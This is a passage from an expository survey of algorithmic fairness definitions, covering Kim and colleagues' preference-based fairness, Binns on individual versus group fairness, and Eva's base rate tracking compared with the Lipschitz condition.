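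The definition changes the result in Dwork and Ilvento's advertising example, where a new parent saw a job advertisement 24% of the time and an equally qualified person saw it 64% of the time. A parent who would rather see household goods has no complaint, but the allocation can satisfy the definition even if the parent would rather see the job. Suppose the parent values the job advertisement at 1, the household goods at 0.6 and an empty space at 0. The parent's actual chances, 24% for the job and 70% for the household goods, are worth 0.66. A 64% chance of the job advertisement and no chance of the household goods would be worth only 0.64. This alternative would count as similar treatment if the shopping metric puts the two people 0.5 apart, because the other person has the same chance of seeing the job and a 20% chance of seeing the household goods. The parent's actual treatment is worth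 more than this alternative, so it satisfies the definition. Someone who thinks equal access to job advertisements matters in itself will find this too permissive.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes it is fair to depart from equal treatment whenever the people concerned prefer it, whereas the law may sometimes require equal treatment regardless of preferences. The definition also takes the available outcomes as given, although these may already suit the majority best, and it assumes that people's preferences are known. A platform that has less data on a minority may misjudge its preferences and then cite those supposed preferences to justify worse treatment.

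The same idea can relax statistical parity. An employer that offers full-time jobs to all of its male applicants but only 80% of its female applicants violates parity. Kim and colleagues would still count this as fair if the other 20% of women prefer the part-time jobs they got, because every woman is then at least as happy as she would be if everyone worked full time.

### Do individual and group fairness conflict in principle?

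Binns argues that individual and group fairness express the same moral concerns, even though they seem to conflict mathematically. When a metric places two groups far apart, the Lipschitz condition permits unequal outcomes between them, and forcing parity generally means treating some similar people differently.

The argument builds on *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016) by Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. As Binns explains, they distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as a college applicant's determination, from imperfect measurements of them, such as survey answers. What fairness requires depends on how you think the two are related. One view is "what you see is what you get", meaning that differences in the data reflect real differences in those qualities. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that groups don't differ in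 those qualities and any gap between them in the data comes from structural bias.

Binns applies this to both individual and group fairness. Suppose group A's SAT scores are on average 100 points below group B's. A college that attributes the gap to adversity outside the applicants' control can require statistical parity, or it can use a similarity metric that treats 1500 in group A as equal to 1600 in group B. A college that attributes the gap to the applicants' own choices can use an unadjusted metric. It can also require equal calibration, a group measure under which predictions must be equally reliable in both groups. For example, of the people predicted to have a 70% chance of graduating, 70% should graduate in each group.

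| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Their members' choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

The familiar conflict is between an unadjusted similarity metric and statistical parity, which rest on different beliefs about why the groups differ. Binns notes that two group measures can conflict in the same way. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, researchers showed that a score can't in general be equally calibrated across groups and also have equal false positive rates.

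Both Binns and the mathematicians can be right, because the theorems apply to a fixed metric, while Binns allows the metric to change. If the college achieves parity by treating a score of 1500 in group A like a score of 1600 in group B, it treats some people with the same score differently. This violates individual fairness under the unadjusted metric, as Xu and Strohmer's theorem predicts, but it can be fair under the adjusted metric, which classes those people as dissimilar. Anyone who wants parity because they think the gap is unjust has the same reason to reject the unadjusted metric.

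A real conflict remains if people want parity for a reason other than correcting injustice. Suppose the college thinks that only 40 of the 100 points come from injustice. Adjusting the metric for those 40 points leaves the groups 60 points apart, so on Binns's reasoning full parity would be the wrong measure. But the college might also want its students to reflect the wider population. It would then have to treat some applicants differently even though they are similar by its own standards.

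Dwork and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism by proposing an adjusted metric and, where the metric is left unchanged, fair affirmative action. Fleisher observes that they treated combining individual and group fairness as the less desirable option, while *Learning Fair Representations* a year later treated the two as equally important.

Binns also rejects the common argument that individual fairness is preferable because it judges people as individuals and not as members of a group. A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still generalises about groups, though smaller ones. Räz replies that if the features are detailed enough, no two people share them and the system can distinguish everyone. But a system that is allowed to treat each person differently does not necessarily consider each person's circumstances, which is what judges mean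 by individual justice.

### Comparing groups by their base rates

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) argues for replacing the comparison of individuals with base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 30% of one group and 20% of another default on loans, their average predicted risks should be 10 percentage points apart.

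Under this requirement, the gap in average scores must be no larger and no smaller than the gap in base rates. The upper limit is the Lipschitz condition with groups in place of individuals. Eva thinks the lower limit is just as important, because it would be unfair to predict that women reoffend as often as men if they reoffend much less. The Lipschitz condition sets no lower limit, so it allows a system to treat everyone alike.

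Eva's main argument is that groups can be compared by their base rates, whereas there is no equivalent measure of how far apart two individuals are. If machine learning helps build the metric, as Dwork and colleagues suggested it could, a second algorithm decides who counts as similar, and someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair. Using the Lipschitz condition for the check would require yet another metric. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so produce very different metrics. Letting people choose their own metric, also suggested in 2012, doesn't solve the problem either. A member of a minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that ignores racial bias, and the system would then count as fair however biased it was.

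Base rate tracking is also stricter than the Lipschitz condition in some cases. Suppose everyone in group $S$ has a 50% chance of defaulting, while half of group $T$ is certain to default and the other half is certain to repay, so the base rates are equal. Suppose also that the metric is the difference in people's chances of defaulting. Each member of $S$ is then 0.5 from each member of $T$, so a system that gives everyone in $S$ a risk score of 0 and everyone in $T$ a score of 0.5 satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Base rate tracking forbids these scores because it requires groups with equal base rates to have equal average scores.

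But base rate tracking can't detect unfairness within a group. Eva concedes that it has trouble with two of the six practices in the 2012 catalogue, self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism. If a lender swaps the risk scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, the group's average doesn't change. The Lipschitz condition would rule out the swap, given a suitable metric. Eva replies that no such metric is available, and that regulators can add other group measures, such as equal error rates, which would reveal the problem if the lender swapped many scores in one group.

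This reply has weaknesses. A lender could swap scores equally often in both groups and keep the groups' error rates equal, although a calibration check might catch this. Group rates would also miss reverse tokenism. Some of the measures conflict with each other. Eva notes a proof that, except in trivial cases, full base rate tracking is incompatible with having both false positive rates and false negative rates equal across groups.

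Base rates don't remove the need for moral judgement either. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, and whether to compare rates by difference or by ratio, which Eva leaves open. The recorded rates may themselves be unjust. If the police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another, the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and base rate tracking will require the risk scores to reproduce that exaggeration. Eva answers that a test of predictions can't also be a test of how people collected the data or how they use the results, and that a decision-maker could still give the disadvantaged group preferential treatment afterwards.
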